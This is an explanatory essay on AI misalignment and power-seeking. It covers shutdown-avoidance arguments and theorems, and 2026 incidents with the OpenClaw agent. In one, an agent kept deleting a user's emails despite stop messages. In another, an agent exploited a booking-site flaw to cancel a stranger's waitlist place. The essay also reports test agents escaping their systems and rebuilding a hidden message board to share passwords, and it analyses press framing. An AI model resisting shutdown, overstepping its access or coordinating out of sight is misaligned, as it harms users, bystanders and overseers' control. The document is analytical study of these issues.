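This does limit how much the robot will give up to stay on, but disabling a switch may take little effort. The robot also has more to lose in a longer job. If it is going to fetch 1,000 coffees and a shutdown would be permanent, a 5% chance of shutdown means losing 50 coffees on average, so it would give up as many as 50 to stay on. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version in *The Shutdown Problem*. Under fairly mild conditions, agents will often try to influence whether someone presses their off button, and more patient agents will give up more to do it. An assistant that looks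 after Ruth's bookings for years is more like the robot fetching 1,000 coffees than one fetching a single coffee.

According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), instrumental convergence is more likely to predict what agents do if they have a chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power. A kitchen robot has no such chance, so the coffee example is a good way to explain why a machine might guard its off switch but not why it might try to take over a country.

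### Wouldn't a clever machine know what you meant?

Rossi's question has become more pressing as language models have improved. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tried one of Russell's examples on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In the example, a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad told the model to suppose it was such a system and asked whether it would consider doing this. It refused and explained that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering.

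The usual reply, which Yudkowsky made in his 2024 note, is that understanding a wish is different from being motivated by it. The coffee robot's calculation contains no term for its owner's wishes, so understanding her better doesn't change the scores. That understanding might even help the robot guess when she is about to reach for the switch.

The reply defends the coffee argument but doesn't show that real systems are like the coffee robot. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could recognise the objection to giving people tumours, but not whether it would act on that objection during a long task with real tools. Thorstad expects that broad training will usually teach a system to give human interests some weight, and that even imperfect training would rule out the worst cases. Russell's side has to argue that training can produce a system that understands those interests and still gives them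 too little weight.

### Real models don't do these sums

Another objection is that nothing in a current model obviously calculates 0.99 and 0.95 and picks the larger. Neth grants that the transformer, the design behind current language models, doesn't clearly correspond to any such rule. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes Turner's own argument that trained systems don't optimise the reward used to train them. LeCun said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that systems simply carried out what they had learned in advance. LeCun's description has dated, since companies now sell agents that look for new ways round an obstacle.

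The argument can work without a perfect maximiser. A system could learn in training that keeping its access and getting round restrictions tend to help it finish tasks, and carry on doing both out of something like habit. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that punishing this behaviour whenever trainers see it could backfire, because the system might learn to do it more discreetly. But we can predict much less from a habit than from a calculation, because the system may not follow a habit to extremes, or in every situation where doing so would help.

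In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) found that most of the current models they tested sometimes took a useful shortcut of this kind against instructions. They did so rarely, and not necessarily because they were planning against anyone.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Meanwhile, Turner had been trying to replace the argument about instincts with mathematics. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at a conference in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, then ask which actions are best for most of the goals an agent could have.

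A simple case shows how the counting works. A robot can end up in the kitchen, in the garden or switched off, and it stays wherever it ends up. Its goal assigns a score to each of these three outcomes. The scores 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned in six ways, and "switched off" gets the top score in two of them. In the other four, the robot's best plan is to stay on. If the robot had nine places to go instead of two, being switched off would be best for only one goal in ten.

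Turner and colleagues prove much more general versions of this. In a wide class of simplified worlds, keeping options open is the best plan for most goals. An agent that is switched off has no other options left, so agents that maximise their average score over the long run tend to avoid being switched off. In Pac-Man, most ways of scoring the game make it best not to die straight away, including scores that have nothing to do with eating dots. The same reasoning suggests that a robot crossing a room will usually avoid breaking a vase, since a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. Seeking power in this sense can be harmless, or even what the owner wants.

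The proofs don't refer to emotions or instincts, so worries about power-seeking don't come only from imagining machines as people. The theorems don't show that any particular AI system will seek power, because they cover agents that always find the best plan in a finite world. Turner and colleagues concede that real trained systems rarely find the best plan. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that designers don't choose goals at random, but think it may be hard to choose one that avoids the bad incentives.

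Thorstad supports this last point with two examples. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning values among those outcomes favour a crime, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to commit one. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the robot can enter but never leave. If the network is big enough, then by the same counting method most goals favour entering it. Either this is an easy way to make machines safe or, more plausibly, counting goals doesn't reveal much about what a sophisticated machine would do.

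Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training. They considered all the goals consistent with an agent's training and proved that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects to the proof's simplifying assumption that all of those goals are equally likely. Under that assumption, an agent trained not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake. Modern systems apply what they learn to new cases better than that, though imperfectly. The proof may still be a useful warning about situations very unlike anything in training, and a serious shutdown request could be one of them.

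### What the listener has to add

To see specification gaming in the story of the stranger's cancelled table, a listener only has to notice that Ruth's request left something out. The story of the stored key to her email asks for more. For that to explain power-seeking, the listener has to accept that:

1. The assistant chooses actions because they help to get the table booked, and looks for another way when something blocks it.
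2. It can work out that losing access to the email, or being off, would prevent the booking.
3. It has some means of preventing that, such as creating a key.
4. Nothing else it values outweighs the benefit, even if it knows that Ruth would object.
5. The same would be true if she had asked for a refund or a tidy inbox, so the explanation isn't something peculiar to restaurants.

The fourth step is the one LeCun and Rossi doubted, and an errand story usually takes it for granted.

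So far, the argument explains only why a system might store a key or disable a switch. Thorstad points out that most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. If the story is to end in extinction, the listener must also accept that the system would keep seeking power even if this did people enormous harm, and that nobody would manage to stop it.

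## What happened when real assistants were given such errands?

Ruth's assistant is invented, but during 2026 several people told similar stories about real ones. Three of the stories involve OpenClaw, a free program that runs on the user's own computer and connects an AI model to their email, calendar, browser and messages. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, introduced it in November 2025. In a Bloomberg report a few months later, which The Star ran as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, he said the program was "simply not done yet" and meant for tech-savvy people who understood the risks. These users were trying out unfinished software on their own accounts, so some of the failures were to be expected.

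### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people want. In February she was using OpenClaw to archive old mail in some of her accounts. It had been working well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then pointed it at her real inbox, asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

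Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot, which together are the closest thing to a record of what happened next. The agent was running commands to trash every email in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on its list to keep. It had labelled this the "nuclear option". At 6.00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. At 6.01 she told it not to do that, at 6.02 she told it to stop, and at 6.03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed the processes.

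Nothing in Yue's account suggests that the agent tried to stay on, though this looks a little like the coffee robot guarding its off switch. The deletions ended when she killed the processes. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told her afterwards that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the single word "stop". None of her messages consisted of that word alone. The software may have treated them as ordinary conversation to deal with later, though nobody has shown this.

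Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", during which the agent lost her original instruction.

### How an agent loses an instruction

A language model works from the text its software gives it, and it can take in only a limited amount at once, called the context window. For an agent sorting email, that text includes the user's request, every email it has opened and the result of every command it has run, so a big inbox can fill the window quickly.

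According to *Compaction*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, as the context window fills up, the software has a model summarise the older part of the conversation, then replaces the original with the summary. Recent messages stay word for word. The full conversation remains on disk, but the model no longer receives it. Yue's instruction came before all the emails, so it was in the part that the software summarised.

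A summary can describe a task accurately and still leave out a rule about how to do it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such rules side constraints in *Lost in Context Compaction*. If you ask an assistant to email Sarah that you'll be late, but to show you the draft first, the task is telling Sarah and the side constraint is showing you the draft. The task still makes sense without the side constraint, so a summary that omits it doesn't look wrong.

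The researchers based an experiment on Yue's story. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, tools to list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the software compacted it. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to carry on, but gave it no permission to delete anything. The researchers ran the experiment 100 times.

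Before compaction, the agent deleted no emails in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary had kept the user's rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%).

This is good evidence that compaction can cause what Yue described, but it doesn't prove that this happened in her case. A missing rule also doesn't explain every deletion. When the researchers repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still broke it and deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

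Part of the reason may be that the summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In one session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a request for suggestions became a job of deleting promotional and spam emails. Something similar probably happened to Yue. Losing "don't action until I tell you to" isn't enough to explain the deletions, because the rest of her sentence only asked for suggestions. Her agent had been archiving mail in other accounts during the same session, and a summary could easily have merged the two jobs. Yue herself wasn't sure. In replies that appear in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed something.

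She could learn little about this risk from the weeks of success on the test inbox, because a small inbox may never fill the window. When the software compacts a short conversation, its rules are also more likely to be kept. In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries of 10,000-token conversations kept about 90% of the rules, and the share fell as the conversations got longer. Across their main tests, most of them at around 100,000 tokens, the summaries kept an average of 17%.

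Developers could miss the problem for a similar reason. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forcing an agent to compact its context barely changed its scores on standard tasks, where the agent can usually reread what it needs from files. But in real coding sessions, many of the user's instructions exist only in the conversation. In these sessions, compaction dropped rules about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build.

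There are fairly simple remedies. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that picks out the user's rules and attaches them to the summary, and it kept more than 90% of them. OpenClaw's current version reserves part of the summariser's input for the user's own older messages and reminds the agent to save important notes to a file before compacting. But if the summary repeatedly fails its quality checks, the software falls back on a method that the documentation calls "deliberately lossy". For an inbox, it would be safer to give the agent permission to read emails but not delete them, so that it couldn't delete any even if the summary lost the user's rules.

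### How many emails did Yue lose?

Reports differ a good deal on how many emails the agent deleted. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, put the number at more than 200, but that figure isn't in any of Yue's posts that the article quotes. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reported that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told an industry conference that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

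The most direct figure comes from the agent, which told Yue that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", according to a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. That fits the commands in the screenshot, which targeted older mail and excluded a list of emails to keep, so "entire inbox" is probably wrong. The figure also includes archived emails, which were only moved out of the inbox.

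The agent's account isn't fully reliable, though. In the same message, it said that it remembered Yue's rule and had violated it, which is odd if compaction had removed the rule. But Yue had just reminded it of the rule in her question, so it may have been agreeing with her, or it may have looked up the old conversation on disk. Its apology is poor evidence of what was in its context while it was deleting, and people who quote it as a confession of deliberate disobedience are reading too much into it.

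"Lost" may also be too strong. The commands show that this was a Gmail account and that the agent was moving emails to the trash. According to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, users can recover deleted messages from there for 30 days. The agent probably moved some hundreds of emails, and Yue could probably have recovered most or all of them.

### Andrew's gym class

ABC News in Australia published the gym story on 10 August. The user, whom ABC called only Andrew, works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. He was running OpenClaw with a Claude model from Anthropic. Willison (2026) said the model was Opus 4.6, but Steinberger told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the exact model hadn't been specified.

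TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) sets out the order of events most clearly. Andrew thought booking the gym was a chore and asked the agent to do it. The agent soon reported that it had found a way to reserve places much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, so he asked whether it could move him to the top.

The agent found that the booking software didn't check whose reservation a user was cancelling. It tested this on the first person on the waitlist, then told Andrew that the cancellation "actually went through" and that he had already moved from fourth to third.

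Andrew asked the agent to put the person back, but it couldn't, and they would have to rejoin the list at the end. The agent apologised and said it should have done a dry run instead of a live test. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* describes this as regret about the method and not the deed. That is slightly unfair, because according to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026), the agent also said it wouldn't touch anyone else's spots.

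Andrew asked the agent for a gym booking, then asked whether he could move to the top of a waitlist, then asked it to undo the cancellation. He did not ask it to get around the booking window, look for security flaws or cancel anyone's place.

His second request, to move to the top of the queue, matters, but short versions of the story often leave it out. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) mentions it but traces the whole episode to an "innocuous request" to book a full class. The second request is less innocent because it means getting ahead of three people. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) wondered why Andrew was alarmed when the agent had done more or less what he wanted. Presumably he hoped the agent would find a permitted way to move him up or tell him there wasn't one, just as a human assistant would have phoned the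 gym or said no.

Other details are less certain. Most reports say the agent booked classes beyond the limit, but Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* says it only offered to. The same reader of Schneier's blog noticed that ABC's article gave the extra time as months in one place and weeks in another. The harm was also smaller than some retellings suggest. In Raghavan and Schneier's version, the user gets into the class, but according to the messages, one person lost a place on the waitlist and Andrew was still third.

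All of this rests on one user's account. Andrew's job may give him an interest in telling a story about how capable AI agents are, and the company behind the booking software declined to comment on "specific security matters". But the messages are detailed, and Steinberger found the story plausible enough to say the same thing could be done with software other than OpenClaw. He added that the latest models from the leading companies would usually refuse. It seems reasonable to use the case as an illustration, as long as you say where it came from.

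### Messages, tables and eggs

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using OpenClaw at the end of January while he was snowed in. It sent him a news digest at 5.30 every morning. He then gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, and it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also spammed random contacts. The Daily Star later wrote that all 500 went to random contacts, which differs from what Boyd told Bloomberg.

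Bloomberg's report doesn't give a technical cause. Boyd blamed software that someone had "glued together haphazardly", and he rewrote parts of it himself. He also said he realised it was dangerous rather than buggy. It could easily have been both, since getting stuck repeating a step is a common bug that becomes dangerous when a program can text everyone you know.

The trouble that British restaurants reported with automated bookings in November is harder to classify, because a restaurant sees the booking but not the request behind it. Suppose an assistant books tables at three restaurants for one party, leaving two of the tables empty. If the diner asked for all three, the diner was inconsiderate, but the assistant did as it was told. It would be misalignment only if the diner asked for one table and the assistant reserved three to be sure of getting one.

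Also in November, an assistant left a shopper with 72 eggs, which raises the same question, because the number of eggs doesn't show what went wrong. If the shopper wanted six eggs and the assistant ordered six boxes of twelve, it made a mistake about quantities. If the shopper had asked it to reach the minimum for free delivery and it filled the basket with eggs, that would be specification gaming.

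### Which of these are misalignment?

| Incident | Was the instruction clear? | Did the agent lose it? | Was a third party harmed? | Could it be undone? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Yes | Yes, according to Yue | No | Probably, for 30 days | Mostly plain error |
| Andrew's gym | Clear about the aim, silent about the means | No | Yes, one person on the waitlist | Not by the agent | Harmful shortcut |
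| Boyd's messages | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, his wife and contacts | No | Probably plain error |
| Restaurant bookings | Varies | Not known | Yes, the restaurants | Often, by cancelling in time | Depends on the diner's request |
| 72 eggs | Not known | Not known | None apparent | Not known | Depends on the shopper's request |

The gym case is the best illustration of misalignment here. The agent still had its instructions and apparently understood them. It made progress towards what Andrew wanted by taking something from a stranger, much as Ruth's assistant did when it cancelled someone else's table. The Australian Signals Directorate's label, specification gaming, fits in the broad sense. The problem was that the agent gave the stranger's place too little weight compared with moving Andrew up the list. It doesn't seem to have taken Andrew too literally, as some commentators said,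 because his request didn't mention cancelling anyone's place.

On a more charitable reading, the agent expected the booking system to refuse and cancelled the reservation by accident. The word "actually" in its message may be a sign of surprise. But it still chose to test this on a real person's booking, and it reported the result to Andrew as good news. If the software had blocked the cancellation, nobody would have lost a reservation or reported the incident, but the agent would have behaved the same way.

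The incident with Yue's inbox was mainly a memory failure, though people often cite it as a case of an AI defying its owner, and Yue herself joked that alignment researchers "aren't immune to misalignment". An assistant that lost the rule and then tried to do what the summary described was wrong about what Yue wanted, roughly as an assistant that reads the wrong column of a calendar is wrong about the date. Storing the rule somewhere safe would fix most of the problem without changing the agent's aims. An agent that emptied an inbox because an empty inbox counts as tidy would be an example of specification gaming, but that isn't what Yue asked for or described.

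Her case remains in doubt because of the messages she sent while the deletion was under way. If the model read "Stop don't do anything" and carried on, compaction doesn't explain why, because that instruction was only seconds old. Compaction also doesn't seem to explain the 13 sessions in which the experimental agent deleted emails despite a fresh reminder. The model may have put finishing the job ahead of the rule, or it may just not be very good at following instructions, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

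Boyd's flood of messages is the weakest example of misalignment, even though he said the agent "went rogue". To call the agent misaligned, you would need some idea of its goal, and it's hard to think of one that sending 500 messages to its own user would serve. Carter Musheno's broad definition would include this case, but also every other case in the table.

None of these incidents shows power-seeking either. Yue and Boyd had given their agents the access that caused the trouble. Andrew's agent gained the ability to cancel other people's reservations, which he had never given it, but it used that ability to move him up a waitlist and then told him what it had done.

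## How did the press and officials tell these stories?

Reporters who wrote about Andrew's gym class worked from much the same facts, mostly from ABC News, but some described a machine that had gone rogue and others described a man who had accidentally hacked his gym.

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) offers a way to compare such versions. A writer who frames an event can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters during the cold war treated civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and presented American support for the other side as the remedy.

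A report needn't contain all four parts, and what writers leave out can matter as much as what they include. Entman cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the first response as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but when they described the same outcome as 400 people dying, only 22% did. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text doesn't prove that it influenced readers.

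### Five versions of two incidents

At least five versions of these stories appear across four news reports on Yue's inbox, nine news reports on the gym incident, and four accounts of the gym incident from outside the press. These seventeen accounts, all in English and many from technology publications, are enough to illustrate the versions but not to estimate how common each one was.

| Version | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
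|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | An AI safety expert loses her emails | Overconfidence | She should have known better | Usually none |
| Rogue machine | A machine breaks the rules | Something in the machine | The machine did wrong | Usually none |
| Careless user | Someone lets a machine do damage | Too much access, or a bad request | The user is to blame | Supervise it or don't use it |
| Badly secured website | Anyone can cancel anyone's booking | Poor programming | The site's developers are to blame | Fix the site |
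| Misaligned goal | An agent does a chore in a way its user didn't want | It pursues the task and ignores limits the user took for granted | Often unclear | Limit its access and approve its actions |

The press treated the inbox story mostly as comedy. 404 Media's headline, *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, presents Yue as the one who acted, and the line below it repeats her own phrase, "rookie mistake". Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* opens with a joke that AI can easily get you to "Inbox Zero" by deleting everything.

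The joke works only because Yue's job is alignment, so it was a good opportunity to explain what alignment is. Gizmodo came close when it warned against trusting a system with "zero sense of what is important". But it had also compared the agent to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and then moved on to people whose chat histories had vanished from Google's Gemini, which Google called a bug. The short article didn't explain how a mutinous computer differs from a software fault.

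IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* tells the incident as a thriller. In a few paragraphs, it mentions "technical glitches", an agent that misread its instructions, missing safeguards and a user who may have written a poor prompt. It also includes a sentence about systems that can be "fundamentally misaligned with human intent". Entman distinguished between scattering contrary facts through a report and giving readers a second interpretation that is as easy to notice as the first. The sentence about misalignment is a scattered fact, since the headline and most of the article are about her run to the computer.

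"Rogue" was a popular word for the gym incident. Engadget called it "just the latest story of an AI agent going rogue", and Tom's Hardware began its headline with "Rogue AI agent". The word suggests that the agent had turned against Andrew, but it was still working for him. Soares hoped to avoid this misunderstanding when he chose Mickey's broom over the *Terminator*.

Android Authority has a better headline, *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (2026). The second half conveys most of the idea, that the agent was serving its user and did something wrong on the way. Describing software with a human word like "trying" helps here. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* likewise challenges the assumption that human-like language in AI news always feeds hype.

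Other reporters made Andrew the main character. Cyber Daily ran "Aussie man accidentally hacks gym with AI agent", and Information Age opened with a man who had "inadvertently turned" his assistant into a cyber attacker. Elon Musk also focused on the user when he commented on Yue's inbox. According to IBTimes UK, he posted a picture of someone handing an ape a rifle and wrote about people giving OpenClaw "root access to their entire life". This is sensible advice about access, but it is less useful for explaining misalignment because it treats the agent as a dangerous object, so readers don't have to ask why it acted as it did.

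Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* reposted the headline and opening of ABC's report, and readers argued at length below it about who was to blame. One thought the user should be liable, like a reckless driver. Another replied that if you press the brake and the car accelerates, you blame the manufacturer. The underlying disagreement was about whether the agent had done what Andrew asked, and so whether it was misaligned.

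An omission misled one reader in the same thread, who accused Andrew of "criminal trespass" partly because the reader thought he had made no attempt to put things right. The reader replied "My bad" after someone else pointed out that Andrew had asked the agent to undo the cancellation. That detail came late in ABC's article and didn't appear in Slashdot's extract.

Several people on Slashdot mainly blamed the website. One called the incident less a hack than "incompetence on the web app developers part". They were right that a simple check would have protected the stranger's place, but this version barely mentions the agent and doesn't ask why it would cancel a stranger's place at all. Another reader replied that walking through an unlocked door is still a crime in most places if signs tell you to keep out. The Next Web included both causes, writing that the gym's carelessness "supplied the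 opportunity" and the agent "supplied the initiative".

Only the misaligned-goal version explains misalignment properly. The comic version mostly leaves it out, and the "rogue" version gives people the wrong idea of it. The other two versions obscure it, although they contain the most practical advice.

### Accounts that named misalignment

On 11 August, the day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate published a notice about the gym. The agency said the agent had achieved what the user asked for, but in a way he hadn't explicitly approved. It presented this as an example of "goal misalignment" and explained specification gaming in one sentence. It added that ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and software flaws can make such behaviour more likely.

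This notice, which uses a gym class as its example, is the clearest official explanation of the idea among these accounts. In Entman's terms, it clearly defines a problem and its cause but makes hardly any moral judgement. Besides its advice to users, it advises organisations that build online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and check who is making a request. Neither set of advice changes how companies train AI models.

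The small scale of the gym incident may have helped the agency reach more people. In an earlier notice, published on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had described the OpenAI test in which models broke into Hugging Face as a demonstration of "advanced AI-enabled cyber exploitation techniques". That notice was addressed to businesses and government, while the gym notice was also for "individuals & families". Households can decide whether to share their passwords with an assistant, but they can't do much about an unreleased model in a laboratory.

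AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026), a bulletin from an Australian cyber security organisation, retold the story three days later. It stressed that the agent had exploited the flaw "without being instructed to do so" but, like ABC, presented the incident first as a cyber attack, which makes better defences seem the obvious remedy.

Axios directly connected the gym to the Hugging Face break-in. At the Black Hat security conference that month, OpenAI had revealed that its agents spent weeks exploiting the company's testing systems before they got out. The agents had found a way to leave messages for later agents and used it to share passwords and attack methods. While dealing with a server outage, OpenAI's researchers wiped this message board without knowing it existed, and the agents built another within two days.

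Axios called these incidents and the gym "vivid examples" of the alignment problem, which it defined as getting software to respect boundaries that humans take for granted. The same short article mentioned the older thought experiments about a superintelligence that destroys humanity in pursuit of a goal. As a remedy, it reported OpenAI's statement that the company was "consciously slowing down research" to put safeguards in place.

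Axios attributed both cases to "the same programmed instinct," at a far higher level of sophistication in OpenAI's agents, but this link is weak. Nobody programmed either system to break in, and Russell's coffee robot shows that the argument doesn't depend on an instinct. The gym agent also ran on a Claude model, which comes from a different company. In both cases, agents got past a barrier to complete a task, but this similarity doesn't establish that they did so for the same reason.

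In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier wrote that he had used this sort of example as a hypothetical in his talks about AI genies, and added, "It's happened." He quoted the messages and concluded that AIs will find and exploit any vulnerability and that people need to improve their defences very fast. This is an odd remedy for the genie problem, because better defences don't change what the agent tries to do.

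One Slashdot reader connected the report to larger worries about AI without an expert's help. The reader imagined asking an AI for an excuse to miss a boring party, and the AI causing a meltdown at the nearby nuclear reactor so that everyone had to evacuate. People had mocked Yudkowsky for worrying about such things, the reader wrote, and now they were happening. Others in the thread called the report "over-hyped clickbait".

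### "The algorithm did it"

Kate Crawford objects that stories about misbehaving machines can let companies avoid responsibility. At Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, she discussed Yue's inbox and described "accountability laundering", in which companies respond to a failure with something like "the algorithm did it". Ahmed proposed the term in *Fortune* as the words of the year. Crawford wanted rigorous testing before people hand their flights and medical appointments to agents. According to Ahmed, she also wanted full transparency and an audit of the whole chain of systems to find out what had gone wrong and who was responsible.

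The criticism applies most obviously to the rogue version, in which the machine is the wrongdoer and nobody has to ask who built it or gave it a browser. But the misaligned-goal version has the same weakness, because a sentence like "The agent pursued its objective in an unintended way" also leaves out the people involved. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises an argument by the researchers Johnson and Verdicchio that an AI system includes the people around the software as well as the software. They warn that debates about AI risk can confuse a machine's autonomy with the human autonomy that drives the harm.

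At least four human decisions contributed to what happened at Andrew's gym. A company trained the model, OpenClaw's developers gave it the means to act, someone put a booking system online without a basic check, and Andrew asked about jumping the queue. The Next Web names all four parties as possibly to blame and quotes a technology lawyer, Hayden Delaney, who told ABC that "software is not a legal person" and so can't be liable.

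An entry in the OECD's international incident monitor leaves it unclear who was responsible. *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) describes the agent as having "autonomously exploited" the flaw, but also describes the system as "used and misused", without identifying a person who misused it. The entry's summary was written by AI, and the monitor warns that its contents don't represent the OECD's official views.

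People can still explain misalignment. They can say that nobody told the agent to cancel the booking, and then say which company released the agent and what tests it had passed.

Some readers doubted the story. One commenter on Schneier's blog took it "with a massive grain of salt" because it came from someone with a financial interest in overselling AI. Men's Fitness later identified Andrew as head of AI at Affinda, an Australian technology company. Another commenter advised believing nothing from the AI business until independent researchers had checked it. People who comment on technology blogs aren't typical of the public, but their suspicion is reasonable, because an agent clever enough to break into a gym's software sounds like an impressive product as well as a dangerous one.

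### Extinction in the news

Some critics think that warnings of extinction serve the AI industry too. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* says that tobacco companies, and other industries that copied them, put off regulation by calling for more research, whereas AI executives talk about existential risk. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that talk of existential risk, which includes extinction, pushes politicians towards rules so strict that they could stop useful innovation.

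The best-known warning came at the end of May 2023, when leading figures in AI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), they kept it to 22 words because they didn't necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the statement, said they hadn't wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". Leaving out the cause and the remedy probably made the statement easier to sign, but it gave journalists little to report about what anyone should do.

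People also joked about extinction. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, described a cartoon from that spring in which a man in a pub has heard that AI could kill humans within two years and says that, on the plus side, we can stop worrying about climate change.

#### How common is it?

The largest count suggests that existential risk gets a small share of press attention, although *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* claims it "gets most of the attention". For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 16,312 described some harm or risk. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of that group and just under 3% of all the articles. Risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, appeared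 in 50.6% of the articles describing harm or risk, and legal matters, such as privacy and discrimination, in 32.9%.

Two of the researchers classified 1,060 summaries of harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then classified the rest. It was much less reliable, scoring 0.60 against the human coders, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it put about 15% of the summaries the researchers checked in a plainly wrong category. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories it detected best, including existential risk. The 7% figure is a rough estimate and covers more than a year of news from before the extinction statement.

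Counting also gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page warning. Entman thought this was a common fault in studies of this kind. Existential risk could dominate a debate among politicians while appearing in few articles.

Allaham and colleagues classed misalignment as an existential risk because the articles they read described AI working against human interests as a threat to humanity. A story like Andrew's would probably have counted as a safety or performance risk, and neither is among the six categories they reported. So their figures don't measure how often the press explained misalignment through small, everyday examples.

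In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) applied a different list of risks to 12,385 articles from six countries. They hand-coded 300 descriptions of harm, and GPT-4o matched their codes much better this time, scoring 0.90. About 20% of the American articles covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations". This much higher figure does not necessarily mean more attention to misalignment, because the category includes chatbots with weak safeguards as well as the end of civilisation.

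The mix seemed to depend on the outlet's politics. In the American articles, left-leaning outlets tended to write about systems that were weak or unreliable, and right-leaning ones about systems powerful enough to cause mass harm or extinction. This contrast comes from examples rather than a count. Among articles about harm, the global study found existential risk in 9.1% of those from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones.

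The two studies aren't independent, since they draw on the same news database for the same period, and both mostly miss paywalled articles. Their data also end in October 2024, more than a year before Yue and Andrew tried OpenClaw, so they don't show how coverage changed once ordinary chores given to AI started going wrong.

#### Who speaks, and what do they propose?

Allaham and colleagues counted risks but not speakers or remedies, so the evidence on those two comes from other, mostly older research. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a study of British coverage from 2018, which found that 33% of sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

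Who speaks in an article seems to affect its tone. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 points, with high agreement. Articles were more positive when only developers or sellers discussed their own AI. Overall, the newspapers were cautious and wrote more about everyday uses and present effects than about speculative futures. The articles predate ChatGPT, so the findings serve only as a baseline for later coverage.

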